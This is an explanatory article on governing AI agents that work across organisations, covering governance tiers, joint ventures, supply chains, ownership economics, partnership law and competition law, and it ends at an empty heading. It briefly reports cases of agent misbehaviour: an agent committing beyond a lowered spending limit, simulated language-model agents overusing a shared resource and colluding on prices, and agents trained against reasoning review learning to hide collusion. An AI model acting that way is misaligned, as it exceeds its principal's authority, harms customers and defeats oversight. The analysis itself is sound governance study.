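# Governing AI agents across organisations, from private enclaves and joint ventures to supply chains

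## What changes when agents work across organisations

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal with limited human intervention. It plans a step, acts through tools such as a database or a payment service, observes the result and plans again. Most agents now in use combine a large language model, which does the planning, with software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

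Organisations first used agents to work on their own documents, code and customer queries. Some have begun to let their agents deal with partners and suppliers, who are acquiring agents of their own. A company that runs every agent in a system can read all the logs, rewrite the instructions and switch anything off. When its agent deals with another organisation's agent, the company can do these things only on its own side.

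*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) is a report for the Australian government by the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body. It describes two conditions that make it hard to govern agents across organisations. The first is opacity, meaning that neither side can inspect the other's agents, and each side's logs and identity records stop at its own boundary. The second is irreversibility, meaning that neither side can take back a commitment on its own.

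In their example, a company authorises a procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. Partway through a negotiation that lasts several days, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it in the company's access system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Inside a single company, somebody would cancel the order. Here, the seller has a commitment from the buyer and may already have shipped the servers, so the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

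### Who decides, who answers and who pays

Four terms should be kept distinct. Authority is the power to decide or act in a way that binds a principal. Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and face consequences for it. Attribution means establishing which agents and principals caused an outcome. Liability is a legal duty to bear or compensate a loss.

When agents work across organisations, authority, accountability, attribution and liability can each fall to a different party. Suppose a clinic buys vaccines through a purchasing agent. The clinic has the authority, because it decides what the agent may order and at what price. The licensed wholesaler that supplies the doses is accountable, because it must explain any spoiled batch to the medicines regulator and could lose its licence. During delivery, a haulier's agent reads a storage temperature of 5 degrees Celsius as 5 degrees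 Fahrenheit and freezes the batch, and investigators attribute the loss to the haulier. The insurer that covered the consignment is liable and owes the clinic its price.

In a single firm the four usually coincide, so people can use one word, "responsibility", for all of them. Across firms, using one word is misleading. A perfect log of the vaccine delivery would settle attribution but not who has to pay, and the insurer can pay without anyone finding out about the thermometer.

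None of the four ends with the agent itself. Reid and colleagues note that nobody can sanction an AI system or hold it answerable, and they conclude that each agent needs an identifiable party who answers for its actions and for the limits placed on it. Finding the right party gets harder as the number of agents grows. Some outcomes have no single fault behind them because they arise from interactions between agents that are each doing what their designers intended. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls the difficulty of tracking accountability in large systems of agents the "problem of many hands". The paper considers a future, far more integrated network, but three companies are enough to produce a modest version of the problem.

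### Three powers and four tiers

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal for dividing up these roles. Ruan objects that in existing software for multi-agent systems, the same agent may write the plan, carry it out and judge whether it succeeded. He calls this a logic monopoly. His remedy is to separate three powers, an idea he takes from constitutional theory, where a legislature, an executive and a judiciary check one another.

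The first step is to set the rules. Agents that represent different interests, such as finance, compliance and engineering, negotiate how to break a job from the organisation into tasks. They record the result in a smart contract, a program that applies the agreed terms automatically. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger that its participants maintain jointly. The contract specifies the goal, the deadline, the order of the tasks, which agents and services may perform each one, the penalties for failure, the emergency stops, and where to find the log.

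In the execution stage that follows, worker agents and ordinary software services perform the tasks within the limits of the contract. The design excludes the high-level reasoning agents from this stage. The work runs in protected parts of a computer that can produce attestations, which are hardware-signed statements of which software is running there.

The third power, adjudication, belongs to people. An adjudicating body checks results before they leave the system, investigates breaches, and can halt the work or impose penalties. Ruan calls this body a Judicial DAO. A DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation) is an organisation whose members vote through software on a blockchain. Ruan uses the term "agent enterprise" for a group of agents that operates under all three powers as an identifiable business unit.

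Ruan's working paper warrants some caution. It has not been peer reviewed, and its main evidence is what Ruan calls a design-level case study, which traces how a financial settlement would run. Ruan also writes from the NetX Foundation, and the design uses the foundation's token, $NETX, for fees, collateral and voting weight, so the paper promotes the token along with its argument. The paper is still useful as a map because it specifies who holds which power at each level.

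Ruan illustrates the four levels of deployment with a bank in Singapore that has to reconcile its ledgers across currencies and countries. The bank begins with a private enclave, an agent system in which one organisation sets the rules, runs the agents and oversees them. The bank's own agents convert the currencies, match the entries and flag discrepancies.

The bank's regulatory reporting belongs to the second tier. The bank shares a reporting system with a compliance auditor in Frankfurt, and the two set the system's rules and oversee it together. This counts as a joint venture here, whether or not the partners form a company. The auditor's agents can verify that records satisfy a rule without seeing the raw transactions. Ruan's second tier also includes a looser arrangement called a modular federation, in which organisations contribute separate services under common rules without sharing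 a full system.

The bank gets its exchange rates from a fintech in London, which normalises them on its own system. This is a cascaded supply chain, the third tier, in which each organisation runs its own agent system and delegates part of a task to the next. The fintech keeps its rate models private, but the bank may inspect the service it receives. Ruan describes a check that the rates arrive with a precision of eight decimal places.

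Suppose the fintech buys its raw rates from a data supplier with which the bank has no agreement. This hypothetical supplier, which does not appear in Ruan's paper, adds a link to the chain.

Ruan's last tier is a global "Web of Services", where agent enterprises find one another through a public marketplace without an earlier contract. The bank's agents might get a feed of regulatory updates there from an open-source community they have never dealt with. The table shows who holds each power at each tier.

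| Tier | Sets the rules | Executes | Adjudicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private enclave | The organisation's product team, with its agents | The organisation's development and operations teams, with their agents | The organisation's security and compliance teams |
| Joint venture or modular federation | All partners together | Joint venture: the partners' agents in one shared system. Modular federation: each partner runs the service it contributes | One body that all partners join |
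| Cascaded supply chain | Each organisation for its own system; client and provider negotiate the terms of the delegated task | Each organisation in its own system | Each organisation's own body; the client joins the provider's body only to inspect the service |
| Web of Services | A global DAO for the common rules; each enterprise for its own | Each enterprise, partly on shared public infrastructure | Local bodies first, then the global DAO |

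The bank has less control in the supply chain (third row) than in the joint venture (second row). In the joint venture it votes on every rule and has a seat on any body that judges breaches, while in the supply chain it has a say over one negotiated task and can inspect only one step down the chain. Ruan presents this as a protection for the provider, whose methods and infrastructure stay hidden, and it surely does protect a fintech whose business is its rate models. But it also means that the bank's influence over the people who do its work shrinks with every delegation.

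### Sorting by shared rules

Reid and colleagues define a tier by the minimum common governance that binds any two agents in an interaction, and they identify three tiers.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent. It can impose any controls it likes, and it trusts the agents because it knows where they came from.

Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under a framework that binds them all. The framework consists of an agreement, which sets out obligations and rules for resolving disputes and allocating liability, and common infrastructure, which enforces part of the agreement through, for example, fixed message formats, shared identity records and monitoring of the whole population of agents. The participants may write the framework themselves, or a mediating party such as a marketplace may set the terms for everyone.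 Reid and colleagues compare this arrangement with civil aviation. A flight from Sydney to Singapore passes between two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, which is routine because both countries work within one international framework.

Open environments have no central authority, and an agent may meet counterparties nobody can vouch for. An organisation that deploys agents there has two main options. It can restrict its agent so tightly that a hostile counterparty gains little, or it can adopt voluntary standards and deal with others that do the same. The second option depends on public registries of identity and reputation, which Reid and colleagues describe as largely immature.

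An organisation chooses which tier to operate in, regardless of what its technology can do, and one system can operate in two tiers at once. For example, a company's customer-service agent is under federated governance when it deals with a known customer who has accepted the terms of use and can be relied on to follow them. The same agent is in an open environment when an anonymous visitor, or that visitor's agent, types into the same chat window.

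Ruan classifies systems by who owns and runs them, while Reid and colleagues classify them by which rules the parties share, so the two sets of tiers only partly match. A private enclave is singular governance as long as one organisation deploys every agent in it. But Ruan also allows outside firms to bring their agents into an enclave while the host controls the rules, which already looks like federated governance with the host as mediator. He partly concedes this when he writes that an enterprise that admits third-party agents has crossed into "consortium territory". Joint ventures and modular federations are plainly federated, and their participants write the framework.

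Ruan's global tier is federated governance by the Gradient definition, not an open environment, because one body maintains the framework for every participant. Its members may be strangers to each other, but Ruan requires them to post collateral on entry and to accept a common constitution with a court above it. The agents whose principals never joined make up the open environment.

Ruan groups his second and third tiers together as a "trusted consortium", a small number of known organisations with contracts between them. He uses the grouping to argue that a single organisation can manage with an ordinary database, a consortium benefits from a blockchain without strictly needing one, and only the global tier must have one. His design still uses a blockchain at all four tiers, mainly so that an enterprise can move up a tier without rebuilding. "Trusted consortium" is a fair description of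 a joint venture, where every member accepts the same rules, but in a supply chain it applies only between organisations that deal with each other directly. The bank and the fintech each keep their own register of approved providers, and nothing in the arrangement adds the fintech's suppliers to the bank's register.

### A chain with an agreement missing

The bank has an agreement with the fintech, and the fintech has one with the data supplier, but the bank and the data supplier have no agreement with each other. Which tier does this arrangement belong to?

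How the Gradient definition classifies the chain depends on what counts as an interaction. Suppose only direct exchanges count. A and B exchange messages under a contract, so their link falls in the federated tier, as does the link between B and C. A and C exchange nothing, so the definition doesn't cover them as a pair, and the chain as a whole has no tier.

One cannot work out the missing tier from the two that are known, because being bound by common rules does not carry over from one pair to the next. Let R(A,B) be the set of rules that bind both A and B. In this case, R(A,B) and R(B,C) are non-empty, but R(A,C) is empty. Any rule that bound all three parties would also be in R(A,C), so no such rule exists. The bank's contract might require rates no more than an hour old while the supplier's contract provides for a daily update, and both contracts would be valid.

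A diagram in the same report gives a different definition, the governance common to *all* interacting agents. Reid and colleagues also count as a link any channel through which one agent affects another, and C affects A through B. On this reading the whole chain has a tier, and it is the lowest one, an open environment, because no rule is common to all three. The recommended approach in open environments is to treat every counterparty as potentially hostile and verify what it claims, but the bank never deals directly with the supplier and has nothing of the supplier's to verify. Calling the chain open also obscures the two contracts, which are the only levers anyone in the chain has.

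So the pairwise reading doesn't cover the two ends of the chain, and the collective reading treats organisations linked by contracts as if they had no agreements. A usable description probably needs both a tier for each link and a list of the pairs of parties that affect one another but share no rule. In the bank's case, that list has one entry. The list grows quickly as the chain gets longer. A chain of five organisations in which only neighbours have agreements contains four links and six pairs without an agreement.

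Ruan's scheme classifies the whole arrangement as a cascaded supply chain, but this doesn't give the bank oversight of the supplier. The bank may inspect the fintech and the fintech may inspect the supplier, but the bank has no right to inspect the supplier directly. Ruan sends disputes that cross institutional boundaries to the global DAO, which would provide the missing common authority if the supplier had joined the NetX system, but a supplier that sells its rates under an ordinary contract has not joined.

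In a hypothetical case, the supplier sends yesterday's rate of 1.46 Singapore dollars to the euro when today's is 1.49. The fintech passes it on as 1.46000000, which passes the bank's inspection because it has eight decimal places. The bank's ledger then understates a balance of 10 million euros by 300,000 Singapore dollars. The bank had authority over the decision to delegate, and the fintech had authority over the choice of supplier. The bank and its auditor answer for the finished report, but attribution leads to the supplier, which neither of them may have heard of. Whether the supplier bears the loss depends on two contracts, neither of which is between the bank and the supplier.

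### What organisations run today

Little of this exists in full yet. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies about their practice in mid-2026, including online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that supply agents. Even within single organisations, they found few systems of deliberately connected agents, with coding tools the main exception. Customer-facing agents mostly do narrow, high-volume work under strict limits. Where several serve one customer, each tends to pass the whole query to the next, and often only one is active at a time.

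A few deployments cross company lines. Pactum's agents negotiate at scale with Walmart's suppliers within limits that Walmart sets, but people still negotiate on the supplier side. In freight, HappyRobot's agents negotiate rates with carriers and book loads by phone and email for operators such as DHL, Ryder and Flexport, usually with a person on the other end. Reid and colleagues regard agents on both sides as a near-term extension of such systems. This is plausible, but the harder conditions they describe, such as two agents understanding the same word differently, arise only when both sides use agents.

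An example from banking is closer to the joint venture. In 2025 Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, ran a trial in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing customer data. Reid and colleagues cite the trial as a sign of interest in such collaboration, but do not claim that the banks' agents interacted.

Payments are the area where agents have come closest to dealing with several organisations at once. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026. Holders of Commonwealth Bank debit cards and Westpac credit cards can authorise an agent to complete a purchase, and the shop, the shop's bank and the card issuer can each recognise that an agent made it. Reid and colleagues list the service under open environments, although the shop and the two banks already share the card network's rules, so here too the tier depends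 on which pair of organisations one considers.

None of these four cases involves an agent at one company delegating to an agent at a second, which then delegates to an agent at a third. Evidence about longer chains has to come from simulations, security tests and what is known about subcontracting between people.

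## Joint ventures that share one agent system

The bank in Singapore could hire the Frankfurt auditor as a contractor and keep sole control of its reporting system. If the two run the system together, the bank needs the auditor's agreement to change a rule. Ruan's two forms of this arrangement, the jointly run system and the modular federation, differ in how much control each partner hands over.

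### One shared system or separate modules

In the jointly run system, agents from every partner work in one environment. Staff from all the partners design its services together, and customers reach those services through common entry points. Each partner keeps its older applications and databases outside, behind a controlled connection, but lets the venture's adjudicating body decide what the shared agents may fetch from them. Ruan therefore requires every partner to join that body, and he assumes that the partners already trust one another.

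In a modular federation, one partner might supply the agents that coordinate the work while others supply business logic, a dataset or security checks. Each module runs in its own protected environment, which should stop a fault in one partner's agents from spreading to another's data. Ruan compares this form to a strategic alliance, in which companies coordinate their contributions but operate separately.

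| | Jointly run system | Modular federation |
|---|---|---|
| What a partner exposes | Controlled access to its internal applications and data | The service or dataset it contributes |
| What it decides | The design and rules of the whole system, together with the others | How its own module works, and the common rules together with the others |
| What it can withdraw | Its connections and its own agents, but no separable share of what the partners built together | Its module, which the others must then replace |

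The last row is inferred from where the assets are held, because Ruan's account of federated deployments gives no procedure for leaving by choice. His example also mixes the two forms. The bank and the auditor govern a single shared system, but he gives them modular roles, with the bank providing data and the auditor providing the logic that checks it. An actual contract would have to specify which form applies, because a departing auditor can take its own module but can't take half of a shared system.

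### The bank and the auditor at work

Suppose the two partners prepare a quarterly report for a regulator. Their agents first negotiate a contract for the job. Before the contract takes effect, software checks it against a charter that a human committee has written. In Ruan's example, this check confirms that the contract's access rights comply with rules on moving data across borders.

The bank's side then extracts the ledger entries and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The statement might be that two sets of balances match within a permitted margin. The auditor's agents verify the proof, while attestations show both partners which software ran. If the agents report a discrepancy above the margin, the adjudicating body investigates whether the data or the matching software caused it.

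The partners share users' payments in proportion to how often the system calls on their components. A small levy on every transaction pays for security and compliance specialists. Ruan intends the levy to give these inspectors an interest in keeping the system healthy, but it also gives them a reason not to halt its work, since doing so cuts off their own income.

Another weakness is that the auditor helps to write the rules, supplies the logic that checks compliance and sits on the body that judges breaches. Ruan separates these three powers between agents and between roles, but in a venture of two organisations, the same two organisations hold all three powers. An auditor tends to be lenient about its own work, a risk known in accountants' codes of professional ethics as a self-review threat.

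*AgentCity* (2026), a related design for separating powers among agents, illustrates the limits of technical separation. One agent drafts a contract, another reviews it, and both must sign before the system can deploy it. The paper acknowledges that the two signatures offer no protection if one adversary controls both agents, which leaves the vigilance of the human adjudicators as the only safeguard. In a joint venture, the obvious remedy is to give the two signatures to different partners. Each partner then has a veto, so the venture needs a way to resolve disagreements.

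### What the partners write down and what they build

The venture needs both what Reid and colleagues call an agreement layer and what they call an infrastructure layer. A shared budget shows how the work divides between them. Suppose the partners' agents share a fixed daily allowance of calls to an outside service. Each agent does its own job better by calling freely, so together they use up the allowance early and every task stops, including those of agents that made few calls.

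The agreement can set a limit for each partner, and the infrastructure can charge for calls, ration them, or slow all the agents down as the allowance runs low. Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint won't last, because a partner that holds back loses out to partners that don't. They cite a simulation called GovSim, in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a capacity to absorb pollution. Under neutral instructions, the models quickly exhausted the resource in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. The simulation can't show how often business agents would do the same, but it suggests that partners should specify conservation as a goal rather than rely on the agents to infer it.

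Other matters depend mainly on the agreement. The infrastructure can reject any message that lacks a "deadline" field, but it can't ensure that both partners mean the same thing by a deadline. The partners have to define such terms, name arbitrators, set standards of evidence and decide for how long either side may cancel a large commitment. Testing requires both the agreement and the infrastructure, because neither partner can simulate the other's agents accurately. The agreement must oblige both partners to take part in joint tests, and the infrastructure must provide somewhere to run them.

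The same report sorts federated systems by who sets the rules and by whether the participants' interests are shared or divergent. Contributors whose coding agents work on a common open-source project set their own rules and want the same result. A buyer and a supplier whose agents bargain under a standing agreement also set their own rules, but each wants a better price. When a mediator sets the rules, interests may be shared, as between an insurer's claims agent and a customer who has accepted its terms, or divergent, as between the pricing agents of competing sellers in an online marketplace.

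The bank and the auditor set their own rules, but the second dimension is harder to apply to them because their motives are mixed. Both want the regulator to accept the report, but the bank would also like few queries about its ledgers, while the auditor would rather raise too many than miss one. Reid and colleagues recognise mixed motives as a risk factor, and most joint ventures probably have them. If a venture writes its rules for partners with identical interests, those rules won't help when the partners divide the revenue.

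### Why share a system when one could buy a service

Sharing control is slow, and the bank doesn't need it to buy exchange rates from the fintech. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), the economist Oliver Williamson explained such choices by transaction costs, the costs of writing, policing and renegotiating a contract. These costs rise when the future is uncertain and when one side must invest in something that has little value outside the relationship. Many suppliers sell exchange rates, so the bank can switch if the fintech raises its price. An auditor that has spent a year adapting its agents to one bank's ledgers can't easily sell that work elsewhere, and the bank can't quickly replace the auditor. Either could then demand better terms, a problem economists call hold-up.

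Ruan cites Williamson to support his progression from contracts between two parties to a common constitution under a DAO, which he treats as the counterpart of hierarchy within a firm. The comparison is loose, because two partners with equal votes have no one above them who can end a dispute by giving an order, as a manager can between two departments of a firm.

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, asked who should decide what a contract leaves open. They called this power residual control and defined owning an asset as having residual control over it. Hart and John Moore (1990) extended the analysis to larger groups in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*.

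A hypothetical example shows why residual control affects what partners invest. Suppose the auditor can spend 60 on adapting its agents, which would make the system worth 100 more to the bank. The partners can't describe the adaptation in a contract in advance, so they bargain over the gain after the auditor has spent the money. If each partner can veto the use of the system, neither gets anything without the other, and they split the 100 evenly. The auditor foresees that it would receive only 50 after spending 60, so it doesn't invest, and the partners miss out on a net gain of 40.

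Now suppose the auditor alone controls the system and could sell the improved service to other banks for 80. It will accept no less than 80 from the bank, and the two split the remaining 20 equally. The auditor receives 90 and makes the investment. But the bank now has less incentive to make its own investments, for instance in cleaner data.

In Hart and Moore's basic model, therefore, two parties should never both hold a veto over the same asset. This is an argument against the jointly run system, at least where the partners' investments matter and they deal with each other only once. Maija Halonen's *Reputation and the Allocation of Ownership* (2002) showed that joint ownership can do better when the parties deal with each other repeatedly, because a breakdown would hurt both badly and so each has a strong reason to cooperate. The bank and the auditor file a report every quarter, so her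 argument may well apply to them, but it gives little support for joint ownership in a venture set up for one project.

Ruan's smart contracts leave less open than an ordinary contract because they fix data formats, budgets and penalties in advance, but they can't cover what nobody foresaw. For example, a rival bank might offer to license the checking agents, or the auditor might propose to retrain them on ten years of the bank's archives. Whoever decides such questions has residual control of the system, regardless of who owns it on paper, so the partners should negotiate seats on its governing committee as thoroughly as they negotiate the division of revenue.

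### Five members and an urgent change

A venture with more than two members can replace the veto with a vote. Suppose five organisations share a system and a security flaw calls for an urgent change to the rules. Each member backs the change with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If all five must agree, the change passes with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. If four votes are enough, it also passes when exactly one member objects, so the probability is 0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or 92%.

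The additional 33 percentage points come entirely from changes that one member opposed. Any given member has a 6.6% chance of being outvoted in this way on each urgent change, and about a 49% chance of being outvoted at least once over ten. This may be tolerable when the change concerns backup timing, but less so when it gives the other four members access to the fifth's customer records.

A third rule requires four votes out of five, including the vote of the member whose data the change would expose. If that member is as likely as the others to approve, the change passes 85% of the time. But a member is more likely to object when its own data is at stake, so the table also includes a case in which that member approves with a probability of 0.5.

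| Rule | All members back the change with probability 0.9 | The exposed member backs it with probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 59% | 33% |
| Any four must agree | 92% | 80% |
| Four must agree, including the exposed member | 85% | 47% |

In the second case, the four-vote rule passes the change against the exposed member's wishes in a third of all votes. The compulsory-consent rule prevents this, but causes more than half of the urgent changes to fail. A venture can ease this trade-off by letting any member cut off its own data at once and reserving the vote for permanent changes. Ruan expects people to take hours or days to decide, whereas agents act in milliseconds, so being able to stop first and vote afterwards is useful under any of the three rules.

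Ruan calls for consensus on the design of a joint service, but his description of the federated tier doesn't specify what majority the adjudicating body needs. Existing DAOs are a doubtful model. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) found that, among the DAOs it compared, most that vote on a blockchain use a simple majority. Aave, a lending service, requires a margin of 80,000 votes, and Curve, an exchange, requires 51% in favour. These rules count votes without regard to whom a decision affects. Almost all of these DAOs let anybody execute a proposal once it has passed, so an outvoted member can't delay the change by refusing to act.

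### Deadlock, exit and what the agents have learned

Ruan sets out a procedure for deadlock over a task. If the agents that set the rules do not agree within a time limit, a mediating agent restates the disputed terms and asks for new offers. If that fails, a human committee within the adjudicating branch takes up the dispute and may impose terms or cancel the job.

This arrangement works in a private enclave, where the committee answers to one organisation. In the venture between the bank and the auditor, the committee would presumably include members from both, and they could split along the same line as the agents did. The adjudicators also have to write a rule whose breach they may later have to judge. An independent chair with a casting vote would break such a tie, but each partner would then be giving an outsider the residual control it was unwilling to give the other.

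In Ruan's design, the adjudicating body can expel a member by revoking its digital identity and taking its collateral once signed hardware records confirm a violation. *TeeDAO* (2026), a design for sharing protected hardware, has a committee decide on admission, quarantine and removal, so that no single member, including the leader, can change the membership alone. Both designs address misconduct, but most departures from a business venture have more ordinary causes, such as a merger or a budget cut. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (2024) recommends that a DAO's documents explain how members leave, whether by choice or not. A venture's agreement should do the same and also state the notice period, the duties that survive departure and who takes over unfinished tasks.

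What the agents have learned is the hardest thing for the partners to divide. After each cycle, Ruan's system reviews its own performance and revises its procedures. In one of his examples, diagnostic agents discover that a bank's euro ledger responds slowly because its core system limits the rate of requests, and the system switches to fetching records in batches. The new procedure improves the shared system, but it also contains information about the bank's internal infrastructure. Each partner could claim it, and in his chapter on deployment between organisations, Ruan doesn't say which of them keeps it.

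A written procedure is easy to copy or delete, but if the partners have retrained a model on their pooled records, nobody can divide the resulting weights into the bank's part and the auditor's part. Current techniques for making a model forget selected data are also unreliable. The partners could agree at the outset to exclude each organisation's data from shared training, or to let both keep a copy of the model on leaving. Keeping copies suits a bank and an auditor better than it suits two competing banks. A modular federation mostly avoids the problem, because each partner improves and keeps its own module.

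### The venture's legal form

Organisations can form a joint venture by contract alone or set up a company for it. In a contractual venture, each partner keeps its own assets and the contract divides the costs, revenue and duties. An incorporated venture is a separate legal person that can own the software and models, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. The partners hold shares, and their losses are normally limited to what they invested unless they have given guarantees.

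Incorporation settles some questions that Ruan's description leaves open. The company owns what its agents have learned, so a departing partner sells its shares and leaves the model behind. Lawyers have also developed remedies for deadlock that don't depend on agreement. Under a common buy-sell clause, one partner names a price per share, and the other must buy or sell at that price. The first partner has a reason to name a fair price because it doesn't know whether it will be buying or selling. The clause works less well if one partner is known to be short of cash.

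A court may decide that a contractual venture is a partnership. Under the UK's Partnership Act 1890, people who carry on a business in common with a view to profit are partners, even without registration or a written agreement. Most American states apply a similar test, which the parties can meet without intending to form a partnership. Each partner can generally bind the firm in its ordinary business and is personally liable for the firm's debts. The auditor might then owe money on a contract that the bank's agent signed.

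Ruan's way of dividing revenue slightly helps the joint venture's members argue that they haven't formed a legal partnership. It splits users' payments according to how much each component contributes, and under the Partnership Act 1890, sharing gross receipts doesn't in itself create a partnership, whereas sharing profits is evidence of one. Joint control and a common business identity, however, suggest a partnership.

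A contract can reduce the risk by stating that the parties form no partnership until they have met certain conditions. Two American pipeline companies, Energy Transfer and Enterprise, agreed to such conditions when they explored a joint project. A jury still found that their conduct had made them partners, and the trial court awarded more than $500 million. The Texas Supreme Court rejected that result in 2020 and upheld the conditions.

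Caution is more necessary when the adjudicating body is a DAO. In cases involving bZx in 2023 and Lido in 2024, federal courts in California allowed claims to proceed because the holders of a DAO's voting tokens could be members of a general partnership, though the rulings did not decide who owed what. An organisation that joins an unincorporated DAO to supervise its partners may therefore take on a share of their liabilities. Even after incorporation, partners that jointly decide how to use personal data may still share obligations under data protection law.

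### Rivals in one system

The bank and the auditor don't compete. If a second bank joins to share the cost, the system holds the commercial data of two rivals, and competition law applies to what they exchange.

European and American law both prohibit agreements between competitors that restrict competition. They generally don't prohibit a company from watching its rivals' public prices and adjusting its own, even if prices rise as a result. A shared system connects the rivals, which weakens the argument that each company set its prices independently. In the Eturas case (2016), the administrator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on online discounts. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that agencies aware of the message could be presumed to have joined in the restriction unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by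 objecting. If only a company's agent has read such a message, it isn't obvious whether the company was aware of it.

Shared data can be a problem even if nobody sends a message. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software used competing landlords' confidential data to recommend rents to them. A settlement the department proposed in November 2025 would stop the software from using rivals' confidential data to set current rents, and any such data used to train its models would have to be at least a year old. Rival banks could adopt similar limits for a shared agent system, but old data would be little use for pricing a loan today.

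Some evidence suggests that pricing software can raise prices without any instruction to collude. Reid and colleagues cite research by Assad and colleagues on petrol stations in Germany, where margins in markets with two or three stations rose by about 36% after stations began using algorithmic pricing. The software had no channel for explicit communication. The study didn't involve language models, and the researchers had to infer from changes in pricing behaviour which stations had adopted the software.

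The evidence for language models comes from simulations. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) had models set prices in an artificial market, and the models reached prices above the competitive level. Apparently harmless changes to the wording of the instructions affected how far prices rose. Reid and colleagues also report work by Buscemi and colleagues in which GPT-4o agents playing repeated two-player games developed the kind of signalling strategies that covert collusion would need. Real markets have more sellers, new entrants and customers who leave, so the size of the effect in a simulation is a poor guide to a bank's loan prices, and the German margins are a stronger reason to take the risk seriously.

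Detection is harder because the companies that deploy colluding agents profit from them, while customers bear the cost. Reid and colleagues therefore want the agreement to make monitoring compulsory for every participant, and the infrastructure to check for matching price movements across all the agents. They also recommend reviewing the agents' written reasoning, but warn that training agents against this signal would push them towards ways of colluding that are harder to detect. In a venture between rivals, whoever compares all the prices and reasoning records has the information that competitors may not exchange, so an independent body would have to hold those records and keep them from the partners.

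A safer course is to limit what the venture does. Banks have little reason to compete on fraud detection, the subject of Swift's trial, but a joint system that set their loan prices would be hard to defend.

### Consortia that closed and a network that lasted

Companies have tried to share digital systems before, and three prominent blockchain consortia failed in 2022. One was TradeLens, a platform for shipping documents that the carrier Maersk developed with IBM. In November 2022 the two companies announced that they would close it. Maersk said the platform had not achieved the industry-wide collaboration it needed and wasn't commercially viable. Rival carriers had hesitated from the start to depend on a system that Maersk partly owned, and in 2018 Hapag-Lloyd's chief executive said TradeLens needed to be governed as a platform for the whole industry. Hapag-Lloyd and other large carriers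 joined the following year, so doubts about neutrality can't fully explain the closure.

The other two consortia belonged to their users. A group of European banks owned we.trade, a trade-finance platform in which IBM also held a stake. It closed in mid-2022 after it ran out of money and failed to raise more from its shareholders. B3i, which insurers and reinsurers had founded to automate their contracts with one another, filed for insolvency in July 2022 after it too failed to raise new funds. Lack of money is the documented reason in both cases, but it doesn't explain why owners who were also the intended customers no longer thought the systems were worth paying for.

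Swift faced a similar neutrality problem at the start and solved it through cooperative ownership. *The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication* (Scott and Zachariadis, 2014) describes how First National City Bank of New York pressed other banks to adopt its message format in the early 1970s. Many didn't want to depend on a competitor's system, and in 1973 a group of 239 banks from 15 countries founded Swift as a cooperative. It reallocates shares among members according to how much they use the network, so heavier users have more influence. Swift also began with a modest task, replacing telex messages that banks were already paying to send.

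The surviving system is owned by its users, but so were we.trade and B3i, which failed. This suggests that user ownership isn't enough without a service that members already need and will keep funding, which applies to agent ventures as much as to blockchains. One survivor and three failures can't establish why shared systems last, however. Agent ventures also face the neutrality problem wherever one partner owns the system on which its rivals must run their agents.

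The need for scale applies less to a shared agent system. TradeLens needed most of the shipping industry to take part, but the bank and the auditor can benefit from a system with two members. Agents can also read documents in many formats, which may reduce the cost of connecting each new partner, although the partners must still agree on what the terms mean.

Swift is also an imperfect precedent for a jointly run agent system. It carries messages in fixed formats and leaves each bank to decide whether to make a payment, so in this respect it resembles a modular federation. Partners in a single agent system, however, have to agree on how the agents should exercise judgement, and agree again whenever a case arises that their rules don't cover.

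## Passing authority down a supply chain

The bank in Singapore and the fintech in London don't share any agents, so they don't have to agree on how an agent should exercise judgement. They agree on one task, supplying exchange rates in a common format, and each runs its own system. This makes a supply chain quicker to set up than a joint venture, but the bank sees far less of the work.

In *Will bots take over the supply chain?*, Xu, Mak and Brintrup (2021) reviewed 132 papers on software agents in supply chains, the earliest from 1993, and found that industry had been slow to adopt such agents. The usual explanations were immature technology, poor connections to existing supply-chain software and a lack of trust in AI. Language models probably help with the first two. Trust depends partly on knowing on whose behalf an agent may make commitments, and up to what amount.

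### The cascade, from offer to delivery

In Ruan's design, a cascade starts when the bank's own system can't do part of a job. The bank's procurement agents look up the address of the fintech's system in the bank's register of approved providers, rather than searching an open market, and send it a structured offer. The two companies exchanged digital identities before the bank added the fintech to that register.

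If the fintech accepts, rule-setting agents from both companies negotiate a specification that covers details such as the currencies, the precision and the software services for the conversion. They record it on a blockchain as the rules for the interface between the two systems. Each company still decides what happens inside its own system.

The work then passes through two linked smart contracts, which are the only connection between the two companies' systems. Every request leaves through the bank's contract, and every answer comes back through the fintech's. The fintech can pass part of the job to its own supplier by repeating the same steps.

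Each company also keeps its own adjudicating body. The bank joins the fintech's body only to check whether the service meets the specification. If the fintech's agents break the fintech's own rules, that body handles the breach.

In a variant with competing suppliers, the bank sends agents to open talks with two providers at once. These agents then meet inside the bank's system to compare the offers on reputation, price and past reliability. After the job, agents from the bank and the winning provider review how it went. If the winner did poorly, the bank can choose the other provider for the next round.

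When suppliers compete, the bank can stop buying from one without having to prove a breach. But it can only reward what it observes. Suppose one fintech pays for fresh quotes every minute and its rival buys one file a day. When markets are calm, their rates look the same, and the rival can charge less. Over repeated rounds of selection, the bank would then favour the supplier that cuts costs in ways it can't observe.

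### What the bank can learn from the rates

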